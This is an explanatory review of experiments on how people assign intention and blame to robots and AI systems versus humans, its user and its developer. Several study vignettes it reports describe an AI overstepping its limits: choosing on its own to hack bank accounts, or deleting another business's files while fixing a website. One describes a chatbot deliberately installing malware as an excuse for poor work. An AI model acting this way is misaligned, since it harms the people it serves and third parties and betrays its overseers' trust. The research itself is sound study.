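Suppose that an AI system runs the company. It has the goal of increasing profits, it calculates that a new program will also harm the environment (or help it), and it starts the program. The explanations lead to different expectations about what people will say:

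| If the asymmetry comes from... | then for a machine we should see... |
|---|---|
| a moral component in the concept | the usual asymmetry, if what counts is how bad the effect is, since the damage is the same. If what counts is blame, a smaller asymmetry when people blame the machine less |
| defaults | the usual asymmetry if people expect the machine to be against harm, and none if they expect it to have no attitude to the environment at all |
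| what norm-breaking reveals | the usual asymmetry if people think the machine could have followed the norm. If they think it only carried out its program, little or none, because the harm then tells them about the programmers |
| a wish to blame, with or without emotion | an asymmetry that shrinks along with the wish to blame the machine, mainly because fewer people call the harm intentional |
| answering "yes" to condemn | little asymmetry if people see no point in condemning a machine, or if they can condemn its maker in a separate question |

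A smaller asymmetry than with a human chairman would not show which explanation is right, because every row of the table allows for one. An asymmetry of the usual size would be more informative. If people called the machine's harm intentional just as often as the chairman's but blamed the machine much less, that would be evidence against the two explanations based on blame. To test this, researchers would have to ask about both intention and blame in the same study, and preferably also about the attitude participants expected the machine to have.

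Researchers could also vary what participants know about the machine, telling one group that its programmers told it to ignore the environment and another that it had learned to weigh such effects for itself. The asymmetry should be larger in the second group if norm-breaking matters because of what it reveals about the machine, but similar in both groups if the badness of the effect is enough by itself.

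The level of the ratings matters as well as the gap between harm and help. People may think that whatever a programmed machine does is in some sense on purpose, as the students may have thought about the robot Ellis and the burnt cake. That would raise both ratings and could leave the gap unchanged. Or people may refuse to call anything a machine does intentional, which would put both ratings near zero and leave no room for a gap. A missing asymmetry would then show only that people don't attribute intentions to this machine, and we couldn't tell from it whether moral judgement affects the intentions they do attribute.

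Many experiments about harmful robots can't test any of this. The fertilizer story, for example, has no version with a helpful outcome. The attacking robots in Swiderska and Küster's experiments seem to be trying to hurt the old man, so the harm is their aim, not a side effect.

Experiments on groups show that the asymmetry does not require a single human agent. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) replaced the chairman with the company's whole board and asked 65 people how far they agreed, from 0 to 8, that the board had acted intentionally. The average was 7.48 for harm and 1.29 for help. Participants might just have been judging the board's members, so the researchers told 102 others that every member had personally opposed the program and tried to stop it, but that the interests of the company and its shareholders had prevailed. The averages were then 6.94 and 3.81.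 The gap was half as large, but most people still said that the board had harmed the environment intentionally. If people can see a board as intentionally doing something that none of its members wanted, then a robot's lack of a human mind is not enough to explain why the asymmetry would be missing. However, a board is still made up of people who could have decided otherwise, and participants may have had that in mind.

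### A human, a humanoid robot and an android

Kegel and Ghanem (2024) tested the side-effect effect directly with machines in *You Did That on Purpose!* They compared a human with a humanoid robot and an android. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, such as a head and arms, but is plainly a machine. An android is built to look like a real person. Kegel's doctoral dissertation, *Moral Machines* (2025), places her research on the effect in an office, where employees judge a robot's decisions.

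Kegel and Ghanem found that people called the bad side effect intentional more readily than the good one when the agent was a human or an android, but they found no such difference for the humanoid robot. They suggest that this asymmetry, known as the side-effect effect, becomes more relevant as robots become more like humans.

The android result matters more for the theories because it is evidence that people can apply the asymmetry to something they have been told is a machine. This counts against the idea that machines are always exempt. But people may forget that a very humanlike android is a machine. If they were really thinking of a person, we can learn little from their answers about how they would judge a robot arm or a faceless chatbot.

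Appearance is also only one factor that could matter. The explanations in the table depend on what people expect of the machine, whether they think it could have acted differently, and how much they want to blame it. A human face might change all three at once. It would be useful to vary them separately, for example by giving the humanoid robot and the android the same description of how they make decisions and asking participants whether each could have chosen otherwise.

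Kegel and Ghanem also looked for the cause of the android result using mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another by way of a third. For example, harm might make people blame the android, and blaming it might make them say it acted intentionally. If so, people who blame the android equally should give similar answers about intention, whether they read about harm or help. Kegel and Ghanem found that existing explanations of the side-effect effect could not account for the android result in this way.

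This could mean that people judge androids by a process that none of those explanations describes, that the questions measured the process badly, or that there were too few participants to detect it. A failed mediation test is a null result, with the same weakness as the null result for "knew" in the fertilizer study.

Even a successful analysis wouldn't have proved much, because people rate blame and intention at about the same time and it's hard to tell from the analysis which came first. Ngo and colleagues tried both orders with their own stories about human agents. The statistics fitted better when moral judgement led to intention than the other way round, but both orders passed the test. A stronger experiment would change the amount of blame directly, for instance by telling some participants that the android's owner had already accepted full responsibility, and test whether this makes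 them less willing to say that the android acted intentionally.

### Why separate results do not show a difference

Kegel and Ghanem's suggestion about humanlike robots depends on a comparison between the android and the humanoid. It is tempting to think that they have already made this comparison by finding a significant effect for one and not for the other. An invented example shows why that isn't so. Suppose that 200 people read about a robot, 50 in each of four versions, and say whether it caused the side effect intentionally:

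| Invented share saying "intentionally" | Harm | Help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 60% | 38% | 22 points |
| Humanoid robot | 56% | 40% | 16 points |

The standard error of each gap measures how much the gap would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with new participants. With groups of 50 and percentages near 50%, it is about 10 points. By the usual standard, a gap is significant if it is more than about 1.96 times its standard error, so the threshold here is just under 20 points. The android's gap of 22 points is therefore significant (p is about 0.03), and the humanoid's gap of 16 points is not (p is about 0.11). A researcher could accurately report an effect for the android and no significant effect for the humanoid.

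But the two gaps differ by only 6 points. That difference is the interaction between type of robot and side effect, and it is less certain than either gap because the random variation in both contributes to it. Its standard error is

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points,

so it would have to reach about 28 points to be significant. A difference of 6 points is nowhere near that (p is about 0.67). These figures are compatible with a true gap that is up to 33 points larger for the android, and equally with one that is up to 21 points larger for the humanoid. If the true difference really were 6 points, the researchers would need about 2,100 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

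The opposite can also happen, as it did in the German study. Women were 2.5 points more likely than otherwise similar men to call the harm intentional, and 2.2 points less likely to call the help intentional. Neither difference was significant on its own. But because they went in opposite directions, the gap between harm and help was 4.7 points larger for women than for men, which was significant at the 10% level, a more lenient threshold than the usual 5%.

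The interaction therefore tests whether people judge the android and the humanoid differently. A significant effect for the android and a non-significant one for the humanoid don't by themselves establish this, or that a more human appearance makes the effect stronger. With only one robot of each kind, even a significant interaction could be due to some other difference between them, such as their apparent age, sex or friendliness. To show that human likeness is responsible, researchers would need several robots at each level of it.

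The significant effects for the human and the android also do not show that people treat the two alike. In the German study, the gap for a human chairman was 83 points. If the gap for an android were 25 points, it would be significant in a study of ordinary size, but people would still be judging the android very differently from a human.

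## When people blame a machine for harm

In the German study, people who denied that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally still blamed him for it, so they might also blame a machine that never meant any harm. Philosophers have mostly expected people to refuse to blame machines. Robert Sparrow, for example, wrote in a 2007 paper on killer robots that we baulk at the idea of a robot being morally responsible for a death, even if it caused one. People can blame something for causing harm without thinking it deserves criticism, as a driver may when a traffic jam makes her late.

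Stuart and Kneer tested this expectation in the fertilizer experiment by varying whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot, whether he knew about the pollution, and whether anybody fell ill.

### Knowledge mattered more than the kind of agent

Participants rated the wrongness of the action above the midpoint of the scale when the agent knew about the pollution and below it when the agent did not. This was true for the human, the company and the robot, and the kind of agent made no significant difference. Whether anybody fell ill made only a small difference (partial eta squared 0.018).

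The kind of agent did have a small effect on blame. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human and the robot somewhat less, though the robot's difference was not significant when Jarvis knew nothing and nobody fell ill (p = 0.098). A robot that knew about the pollution still got an average blame rating above the midpoint.

Participants' blame for the robot, Jarvis, depended on whether he knew about the pollution. He causes the same pollution either way, so participants who used "blame" only to mean "cause", as with the traffic jam, would have had no reason to take his knowledge into account. Knowledge may have mattered a little less for the robot than for the others, since the interaction was close to significance (p = 0.058).

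### Whether harm lowers the blame for a robot

People usually blame a human more when things turn out badly, as they did in Cushman's story about Jenny's welding. In the fertilizer experiment, participants also blamed the human and the company more when the outcome was bad, though only when Jarvis did not know about the pollution. But they blamed the robot less when many people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect.

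The evidence for an inverse effect is weak. Such an effect requires people to blame the robot less when illness results. Agent and outcome did interact (p < 0.001), but they would also have interacted if illness had raised the blame for the human and the company and left the robot's blame unchanged. The fall in the robot's blame was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and was not significant when it did not know (p = 0.078). Both comparisons point the same way, and pooling them gives stronger evidence, with a p-value of about 0.008. But Stuart and Kneer had not predicted the pattern, and a comparison that researchers pick out after seeing the data is more likely to be a fluke than its p-value suggests.

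Stuart and Kneer offer an explanation based on responsibility gaps, situations where a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. When people have fallen ill, participants may want to find a human to hold responsible, so they play down the robot's blame and keep looking. When nobody is hurt, there is no harm to hold anyone responsible for, and participants can blame the robot freely. In an earlier draft, Stuart and Kneer also suggested that people use blame to teach. After a near miss, people blame the robot so that it will be more careful next time, but after real harm they blame the human whose behaviour they see as the true cause.

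Both explanations imply that illness should increase blame for the humans behind the robot. The experiment couldn't test this, because participants rated only Jarvis. A story about a robot that cannot learn would help distinguish the two explanations, since teaching it would be pointless.

The best later test found no inverse effect. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart gave 347 people a new version of the story in which Jarvis is always a robot and uses the fertilizer despite a 20% risk of pollution. They ran this experiment after the first one, although their paper came out before the first paper's final version. Whether people fell ill made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the robot (p = 0.418). In the first experiment, blame had fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations. With about 173 people for each outcome, the second experiment had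 a more than 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and its result is hard to reconcile with any difference above about 0.3 standard deviations.

The new story differed, however, in that participants also rated the farming company that owned the robot. If they knew that they could blame the company, they may have felt less need to excuse the robot. Hong's study of car accidents, which Stuart and Kneer describe, is also evidence against an inverse effect. People blamed an AI driver more than a human driver for the same accident, and the gap grew with the amount of harm.

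If the effect is real, it could matter for machines that learn from people's reactions. A robot that got less criticism after hurting someone than after a near miss could learn to treat the injury as the better outcome.

### A robot pilot commits a war crime

Sparrow's example was an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned it into an experiment with 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany), each of whom took part in their own language. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and the pilot drops a bomb on a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot is either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system that can make its own decisions.

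Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or a robot (p = 0.207), but they held the robot less morally responsible. The difference in responsibility was medium-sized in the United States (d = 0.62) and large in Japan (d = 0.80) and Germany (d = 1.22). The interaction between country and pilot was not significant (p = 0.088), so the larger difference in Germany may be due to chance.

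People still attributed some responsibility to the robot. On a scale from 1 ("not responsible at all") to 7 ("completely responsible"), its average moral responsibility rating was significantly above the midpoint overall, and in the United States and Germany separately. In Japan, the average did not differ significantly from the midpoint (p = 0.118). Kneer and Christen had first asked how *causally* responsible the pilot was, to discourage people from using the moral question to express causal responsibility. The averages for the two questions did differ.

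The midpoint is not a very meaningful threshold here. If people found the idea of a responsible machine absurd, they should have answered 1, so even an average of 3 would have counted against Sparrow. An average of 4 could also result from deep disagreement, with half the participants answering 1 and the other half 7. In several experiments by Malle and colleagues, which Stuart and Kneer summarise, roughly 60–70% of participants felt comfortable blaming an artificial agent, while about a third did not.

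Participants were more lenient toward the robot pilot, compared with a human, than toward the robot in the potato fields. Partial eta squared for type of agent was 0.16 for the pilots' responsibility and 0.038 for Jarvis's blame. One possible reason is that the pilot story includes a commander, whom participants held more responsible when he had sent a robot. Kneer and Christen also asked about responsibility instead of blame, and about a deliberate killing instead of a side effect.

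In other experiments, people blame the machine as much as the human or more. Awad and colleagues studied cars driven jointly by a human and an automated system, and found that people blamed the system less when both made a mistake. But Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation they tested. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites both results and concludes that whether the machine gets more or less blame depends on what researchers compare. The human's role matters too. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI system hacked bank accounts after a user told it to make money, and participants thought the system was better able than the user to foresee the hacking.

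In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham used stories about driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm. In two of their three studies, participants put more blame on whichever agent had broken a norm, and the effect was similar for humans and machines. Other studies may therefore disagree partly because their stories differ in how clearly the machine is at fault.

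### Whether a machine has to be conscious

Sparrow excused machines on the grounds that they cannot suffer, so nobody can punish them. If ordinary people thought the same way, they would blame a robot only when they believed it could feel. The stories about Jarvis and EMEX2 do not show whether people reason this way.

Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, asked 179 people to imagine future machines that look, talk and act so much like humans that it takes something like an X-ray to tell them apart. Some participants read that these machines are conscious, meaning they actually feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. The others read that the machines do none of this, even when they say "Ouch!". In the story that follows, one of the machines, Sal, notices that a man has left his wallet in a coffee shop, and either returns it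 or steals it.

On a scale from 1 to 6, agreement that Sal acted of his own free will averaged 4.98 for the conscious machine and 2.97 for the nonconscious one. This is a very large difference (d is about 1.4), and it was the same for the theft as for the good deed. Shepherd reports that answers about moral responsibility, blame and praise followed the same pattern, but he doesn't give the figures. (The article labels 1 as "strongly agree" for this experiment, which must be a slip, since Shepherd treats high numbers as agreement.)

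The two machines behave identically, so participants were not judging by behaviour alone. But the nonconscious machine lacks conscious deliberation as well as feelings, and participants tended to deny that it had decided to take the wallet. They may have excused it for that reason rather than because it couldn't feel pain or guilt. More than a quarter of those who read about this machine didn't accept that something could lack consciousness and still behave just like a human, so they may not have pictured it as Shepherd intended.

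People don't always require consciousness for blame, even in humans. In another of Shepherd's experiments, a man called Jim has no conscious control over his left hand, which punches someone in a bar. Participants who had read that Jim was violent and enjoyed fighting tended to agree that he deserved blame (4.23 out of 6), while those who had read that he was peaceful tended to disagree (3.20). Shepherd suspects that the first group simply wanted to blame an unpleasant man.

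Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, followed up the robot experiment to find out which parts of consciousness matter. According to the Conscious Entities blog post *Feeling free* (2019), people gave most weight to subjective experience, especially emotions. That would fit a theory by the philosopher Peter Strawson, who connected responsibility with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. On this view, it makes sense to resent someone who hurts us only if she can care about other people and feel guilty, so it would be pointless to resent a robot without emotions, even if it did damage.

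The psychologists Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle concluded from experiments with hundreds of volunteers that we blame others because we see them as intentional beings who can make choices (Brown University, 2014). Ladak and colleagues describe a study by Monroe and colleagues in which participants rated an "advanced robot" close to the midpoint of the blame scale for breaking various norms.

Jarvis and EMEX2 could both make their own decisions, and participants blamed them without reading anything about feelings. These results seem to support Monroe and Malle. If participants had thought of these robots as they think of real AI systems, they would have credited them with very little feeling, as people did in Ladak and colleagues' survey. But the robots were fictional, and some participants may have imagined that they had rich inner lives. A better test would describe two robots that both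 deliberate and choose, but give only one of them emotions.

### What the machine understands

Kneer and Stuart ran something close to this test in their second fertilizer experiment, where each participant read about one of three robots. The simplest had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. The second also had those two concepts, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The third could do all this and also had something like emotions. For example, it had learned to associate human distress with its own low battery.

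Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and were much less willing to say that it knew it was putting people's health at risk. They judged the third robot much like the second, so its emotions made little difference. Understanding therefore seems to have mattered more than feeling, although a low battery is not much like human distress, and participants may not have regarded it as an emotion.

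Kneer and Stuart's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that people start to blame an AI system once it can understand human minds, because the second robot differed from the first in several ways at once. Knowing what pollution is might have been enough for people to blame it. The story about the simplest robot is odd, because that robot was supposedly aware of a 20% risk of pollution without having the concept of pollution. Participants who denied that it knew about the danger may have been trying to make sense of the story.

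Calling a machine a robot can make people attribute more agency to it and blame it more for harm. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, gave 145 people short reports of accidents, such as one in which a metal rod pierced a worker's shoulder on a production line. Half of the reports each person read involved an "autonomous robot" and half a "machine", but the wording was otherwise the same. Participants rated the robots 0.27 points higher on a seven-point scale for agency, which included self-control and the ability to influence events, and 0.29 points higher for blame. A second study with 143 people had similar results. Participants did not think the robots could feel more than the machines, so a perceived ability to feel cannot explain the extra blame.

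These differences are small. One of the three questions in the blame score was whether the robot or machine had caused the accident, so some of the extra "blame" may reflect judgments about cause rather than fault. Dawtry and Callan's statistics suggest that the higher agency ratings account for roughly half of the extra blame, but participants might also have rated the robots' agency higher because they blamed them more. A third study provides evidence against this second explanation, because the researchers varied the machine's abilities directly. People attributed more agency to a sophisticated military robot than to a simpler one, and blamed it more for the death of a civilian.

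Agency can also protect a robot from blame when it is unclear what went wrong. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) had 48 Japanese participants play a money game against a human, a small robot and a computer in turn. In each of ten rounds, both players chose either to ask for more money or to let the other player have it. The partner's choices came in random order. The researchers falsely told participants that people usually earned 500 yen, so all of them earned less than they expected. Afterwards, participants rated how responsible they and the partner were for the disappointing result.

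Participants held the robot less responsible compared with themselves the more agency they saw in it (a correlation of −0.43), and more responsible the more they thought it could feel (0.34). Neither correlation was significant for the computer. The result for agency seems to contradict Dawtry and Callan's, but in their stories the machine had clearly caused the injury. In the game, the player might have been at fault, and a robot that seems good at planning is less likely to be at fault than one that seems bad at it. Kawai and colleagues suggest that participants saw an emotional robot as acting selfishly from its own motives.

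The correlation for feeling is weak evidence, because with 48 people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.57. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* offers a plausible reason for a connection, arguing that someone needs to understand other people's feelings to grasp how her actions affect them. If so, participants may care about a robot's emotions mainly as a sign that it understands what it is doing.

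### Where wrongness and blame part

Participants in the second fertilizer experiment thought it about equally wrong for all three robots to use the fertilizer (p = 0.622), even though they blamed the simplest one much less. Kneer and Stuart find this puzzling, since it allows an action to be wrong without anyone deserving blame for it. In the pilots and the first fertilizer story, participants also judged the action about equally wrong for human and robot but assigned less responsibility or blame to the robot.

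The wording of the questions explains some of this. Kneer and Christen asked how wrong it was to drop the bomb on the surrendering soldiers, without mentioning who dropped it, so participants could answer without thinking about the pilot. In the second fertilizer experiment, "it was wrong for Jarvis to use the new fertilizer" could mean that using it was a bad idea. None of these studies tested for equivalence, so small differences in wrongness could still exist.

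People give different reasons for judging an action wrong and for blaming whoever did it. In a study that Stuart and Kneer describe, Voiklis and colleagues asked participants to justify their judgements of humans and robots. Participants said an action was wrong because of its consequences or because a rule forbade it, but they justified blame by citing the agent's thoughts, intentions and ability to choose, for robots as well as for humans.

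In the first fertilizer experiment, Jarvis's knowledge affected judgments of wrongness almost as much as judgments of blame, which complicates this division. Bombing people who are surrendering breaks a rule whatever the pilot is like, but spreading fertilizer is normally harmless and becomes wrong when somebody does it knowing that it will poison the water. Participants may therefore have used Jarvis's knowledge first to decide what kind of action he had taken, and then to decide how much he deserved criticism.

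People seem most ready to blame a machine when it has clearly caused harm, could have chosen to do something else, and knew that somebody might get hurt. These conditions increase blame, but people don't treat them as strict requirements. The experiments don't show whether a machine must also be able to feel to be blamed, because the only one that removed consciousness entirely also removed conscious deliberation.

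## How blame is divided among the AI, its user and its developer

Participants in the first fertilizer experiment could rate only the robot, Jarvis. A participant who thought the managers of Shill & Co. should have tested the fertilizer might have given Jarvis a high rating just because she couldn't rate anyone else. Her rating would then not reflect her opinion of the robot alone.

Letting people blame either of two parties helps, but the format of the question still matters. In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, Washington and Friedman (2025) first asked people to assign blame on a single scale that ran from one party, such as a robot, to the other, such as its owner. An answer in the middle could mean that both deserved a lot of blame or that neither deserved any, so their next experiment, with 179 people, used a separate question for each party. When a robot attacked an elderly neighbour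 with dementia who had entered its owner's yard, participants blamed the owner about one point more than the robot on a seven-point scale. When a security guard did the same, they blamed him 1.6 points more than his employer. The results for the robot were close to those for a pet, so people may see a robot more as property than as an employee.

### An AI robs a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, uses a story closer to today's AI agents. Henry Brown, an ordinary user, asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself that the best way is to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank. Fifty people from the United States and Britain rated how much the AI and Henry were each to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100. The average was 78 for the AI and 45 for Henry.

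In their second study, with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided for itself:

| What the AI decides | Mean blame for the AI | Mean blame for Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing important, because Henry tells it to hack the bank | 47 | 87 |
| How to get the money | 74 | 50 |
| To get money in the first place, and how | 73 | 49 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose to rob the bank. When the AI made that choice, whether it had also chosen the goal made no difference to the blame. This is odd, because in the last version Henry only tells the AI about his political plans and his need for funds, and the AI infers that money would increase its own influence, yet participants still gave Henry 49 for blame. They may have thought that anyone who uses a powerful AI takes on some of the risk. Or they may have wanted to blame the people behind the AI, and Henry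 was the only human they could rate.

Carro and Lagnado describe their stories as covering both misuse and misalignment, presumably using "misalignment" for the versions in which the AI chooses the crime. Participants rated blame, causality, how far each party could have foreseen the losses, and how likely the losses would have been without that party, but nobody asked them whether the AI was misaligned. We can't infer this from their blame ratings either. On Christiano's definition, an AI that robs a bank on Henry's orders is aligned with Henry, since it is trying to do what he wants, but participants still gave it a blame rating of 47.

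### The same part played by a human and by an AI

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles for another 160 people, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. Combined with the previous study, this gives a rating for a human and for an AI in each of four parts:

| Part in the robbery | Mean blame for a human | Mean blame for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
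| Hacks the bank on those orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Is asked for money and chooses to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

Henry, the human, got at least 20 points more blame than the AI in every part. The gap was widest in the part about following orders, which seems to have excused the AI but not Henry. Participants may have assumed that Henry could refuse and that the AI could not. Real chatbots often refuse to help with crimes, so a story in which the AI has refused other requests might narrow the gap.

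The table compares two separate studies, which differ in the partner as well as the agent. Participants rated the obedient AI alongside a human criminal, and the obedient Henry alongside an AI the researchers had called "rogue". To find out how much the partner matters, researchers would need to add robberies by two humans and robberies by two AIs. A study by Cheung and colleagues, which Carro and Lagnado describe, used two humans, and participants generally treated the one who carried out the act as its actual cause. So people hold humans accountable for obeying orders even when another human gives them.

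### Bringing in the developer

In a fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story and had participants rate its blame too. When Henry asks only for money, he goes grocery shopping while the AI works unsupervised, and the developer has failed to run proper security tests. Blame averaged 82 for the developer, 68 for the AI and 36 for Henry. When Henry orders the hacking, the developer knew from its tests that the AI could help attack banks but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Blame then averaged 88 for Henry, 78 for the developer and 49 for the AI.

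Carro and Lagnado compared these ratings with those from the second study, whose story had no developer. When Henry had asked only for money, his causal rating was 38 with the developer and 51 without, and his blame rating was 36 with the developer and 50 without. The AI's ratings were 5 or 6 points lower with the developer, but this difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that adding another human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans.

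That conclusion is too strong. Henry's ratings fell by a barely significant amount (p = 0.040 for causality and 0.044 for blame) and the AI's fell by a non-significant amount, but the interaction was not significant, so the study did not show that the two drops differed. Kegel and Ghanem's separate results for the android and the humanoid robot did not show a difference for the same reason. When Henry had ordered the hacking, adding the developer did not significantly lower his causal rating or his blame. However, leaving the AI unsupervised should have made Henry look worse, so the developer's presence may have lowered his ratings by more than the measured amount.

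Supervision seems to affect which humans people hold responsible. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor of an AI or robot more responsible when the system worked under supervision than when it was completely autonomous. They held the other parties who might be legally liable more responsible when the system was autonomous.

In their last study, Carro and Lagnado left out the developer and split the AI into a language model, which interpreted Henry's request and planned the robbery, and an "agentic tool", which stole the passwords and moved the money. When Henry had asked only for money, participants blamed the tool (79) slightly more than the language model (70), a difference that was just significant (p = 0.039). When he had ordered the hacking, they blamed the two about equally. People may care a little about which component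 physically does the damage, as they did with the two humans in Cheung's study.

Henry's blame changed more. It was 28 instead of 50, although he had made the same request and nobody new had done anything wrong. The developer is therefore not the only addition that lowers Henry's blame. The researchers also report that dividing the AI in two reduced its causal rating from 80 to 69, but 69 is the rating for the language model alone, and the two components average about 74.

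### Mock jurors who can no longer blame the AI

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, kept the story the same and removed one possible target of blame, whereas Carro and Lagnado changed the story whenever they added one. They asked 199 Americans, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to act as jurors in civil cases about accidental harm. Each person judged two of four cases, giving 398 sets of answers.

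In one case, a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website and gives it the password to a server he shares with a neighbour. The AI deletes old files to free up space, but most of them belong to the neighbour's electronics store, which loses $100,000. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and its deployer (the company that built it and made it available). Then the researchers told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

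About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. They did so in 37% of answers about the deleted files, but in under 10% of answers about a diet plan where the AI had given safe advice and a clear warning. Most participants never blamed the AI, although they had the option. This may be partly because the researchers had trained them to look for "legally relevant fault", which requires a lack of reasonable care. Some participants did apply that standard to the AI, and one gave it 65% of the fault for deleting important data without asking anyone.

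Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know who would get the AI's share once it was no longer available. Three of their participants started with identical answers about a leaked manuscript and then went different ways:

| Percentage of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with the AI available | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Participant A, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | |
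| Participant B, without the AI | 12 | 47 | 41 | |
| Participant C, without the AI | 25 | 30 | 45 | |

When the AI's 15% share was removed, Participant A gave all of it to the deployer. Another juror who did something similar explained, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Participant B kept the other three shares in the same proportions and scaled them up to total 100%, so the deployer's share rose from 40% to 47%. Participant C reduced the deployer's share and made the victim's much larger.

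The researchers call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the fault ends up with the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measure it in two ways. If the deployer should take over all of the AI's share, B and C both show leakage, as do 73% of the answers that had given the AI some fault. If it is acceptable to scale up everyone's share, only C shows leakage, as do 27% of those answers.

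The lower figure, 27%, better measures how many people shifted blame to the victim or the user, since someone who raises all her answers in proportion has not changed her mind about how the three compare. The higher figure depends on a moral view about what companies owe, which Nguyen and colleagues discuss but don't fully commit to. Even 27% may be too high. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI available both times, so we don't know how many people would have revised their answers anyway, and a rise of little more than one percentage point for the victim or the user can count as leakage.

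Small changes can still matter in court, where a victim's share of the fault may reduce her compensation. Under a rule that deducts that share, an author who lost $100,000 would recover up to $90,000 based on participant A's answer and $75,000 based on participant C's. In a final round, Nguyen and colleagues explained rules like this and showed participants how much each party would pay. Some rules had a threshold at which the victim would suddenly lose or gain a lot of money. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that hadn't learned about it. So most participants don't seem to have chosen their percentages to produce a particular payment.

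### Whether blame is a fixed sum

*Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) argues that how responsible someone is for a bad outcome depends on that person, the outcome and how the two are related, not on how responsible anyone else is. If two people independently poison the same well, neither is less guilty because the other did it too. The paper therefore considers it a mistake to talk, as people often do, as though there were a fixed amount of blame, so that more for one party must mean less for another.

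When the developer was added as a third target, Carro and Lagnado's participants mostly added blame rather than taking it from Henry and the AI. They gave the developer 82 points, while Henry and the AI together lost only about 19, so the average total rose from 123 to 187. When Henry had ordered the hacking, the total rose from 134 to about 215, and neither he nor the AI received less blame.

Even the shift of blame from Henry to the developer need not involve the fallacy. A participant who learns that the developer skipped its safety tests may conclude that Henry was entitled to expect a safe product, and blame him less for that reason. This doesn't explain as easily why his blame fell by 22 points when the researchers divided the AI in two. Participants may have felt that more parties left less blame for him, or the technical detail may have made his short request seem a smaller part of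 the story.

Researchers can also make responsibility a fixed sum by asking people to divide it. In the first study of *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Minjoo Joo gave 180 people stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and had them divide 100% of the responsibility among four parties. On average, the programmer got 40%, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI 8%. The more of a mind people saw in the AI, the more responsibility they gave it and the less they gave the company.

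The fixed total of 100% could produce what looks like scapegoating, because every extra point for the AI has to come from somebody else. A participant might have thought just as badly of the company as everyone else did and still had fewer points left to give it. Joo removed the limit in the next study to avoid this kind of bias. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors also had to keep their total at 100%, as a court must when it divides damages. Blame leakage is therefore evidence of where people move fault under that limit, but not of whether they would think worse of a victim if they could blame each party as much as they liked.

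The AI's 8% of the blame for mislabelling a photo is also far below its share for robbing the bank, which was 64% when Henry was the only other target and 37% when the developer was included as well. The difference is probably due partly to the number of humans who could be blamed, but more to what the AI did, since mislabelling a photo is a malfunction and deciding to rob a bank is a crime.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of having nobody else to blame. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same story, including the developer's negligence, and asking half of them to rate blame for the AI alone and the other half to rate the AI, the user and the developer on separate scales. If the first group blamed the AI more, the difference would be the blame it received because participants couldn't blame anyone else.

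### Whether one AI's wrongdoing counts against others

People can also think worse of AI systems that had no part in the harm. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupts everyone's work. In the other, it downloads ordinary software and does its job. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and did the same for chatbot or human assistants in general.

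The sabotage lowered people's opinion of assistants in general, both chatbot and human. Expected misconduct by chatbot assistants averaged 3.93 after the sabotage and 2.74 after the ordinary day's work. For human assistants, the averages were 3.49 and 2.67. The increase was larger for chatbots, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

In a second experiment with 684 people, Manoli and colleagues called the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans instead of just assistants. Expected misconduct by AIs in general was 3.61 when the AI Ezal had sabotaged the office and 2.51 when it had not. For humans in general, the human Ezal's behaviour made almost no difference (4.15 and 4.05). This time the interaction was significant, which supports a difference in how people generalise from AIs and from humans. Manoli and colleagues describe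 a similar result from 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues on government welfare programmes, in which people generalised more from an AI's failure to other AIs than from a human's failure to other humans.

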